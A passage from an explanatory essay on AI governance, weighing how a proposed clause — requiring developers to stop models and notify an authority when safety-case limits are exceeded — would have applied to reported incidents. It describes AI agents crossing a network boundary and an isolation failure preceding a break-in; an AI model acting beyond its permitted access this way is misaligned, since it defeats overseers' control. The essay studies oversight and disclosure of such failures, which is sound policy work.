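The clause would have applied about six weeks before the break-in, when nobody had been harmed and nobody could have said what the agents would do next. It would also have applied regardless of the agents' goals. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Engineers can establish that a model has crossed a network boundary long before anyone determines whether it has such goals.

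But the team in May would have had to recognise that it was seeing a failure of isolation, and report it. In July, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the message board meant. A developer could also write a safety case that relied on so few limits that almost nothing would count as exceeding them. The authority would need enough expertise to reject such a case, and few governments have it.

The December cryptographic weaknesses are a harder test of the clause, because no model had misbehaved. The clause would have applied only if the developers' safety cases had set limits on their models' mathematical ability. In that case, the developers would have had to stop the models and notify the authority, and other governments, including those that may have learned of the problem from the news, would have met within a week. But stopping the models would not have removed the weaknesses, and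 each additional government at the meeting would have made the method for exploiting them more likely to leak. The authority would need to be able to tell other governments what to repair without revealing that method.
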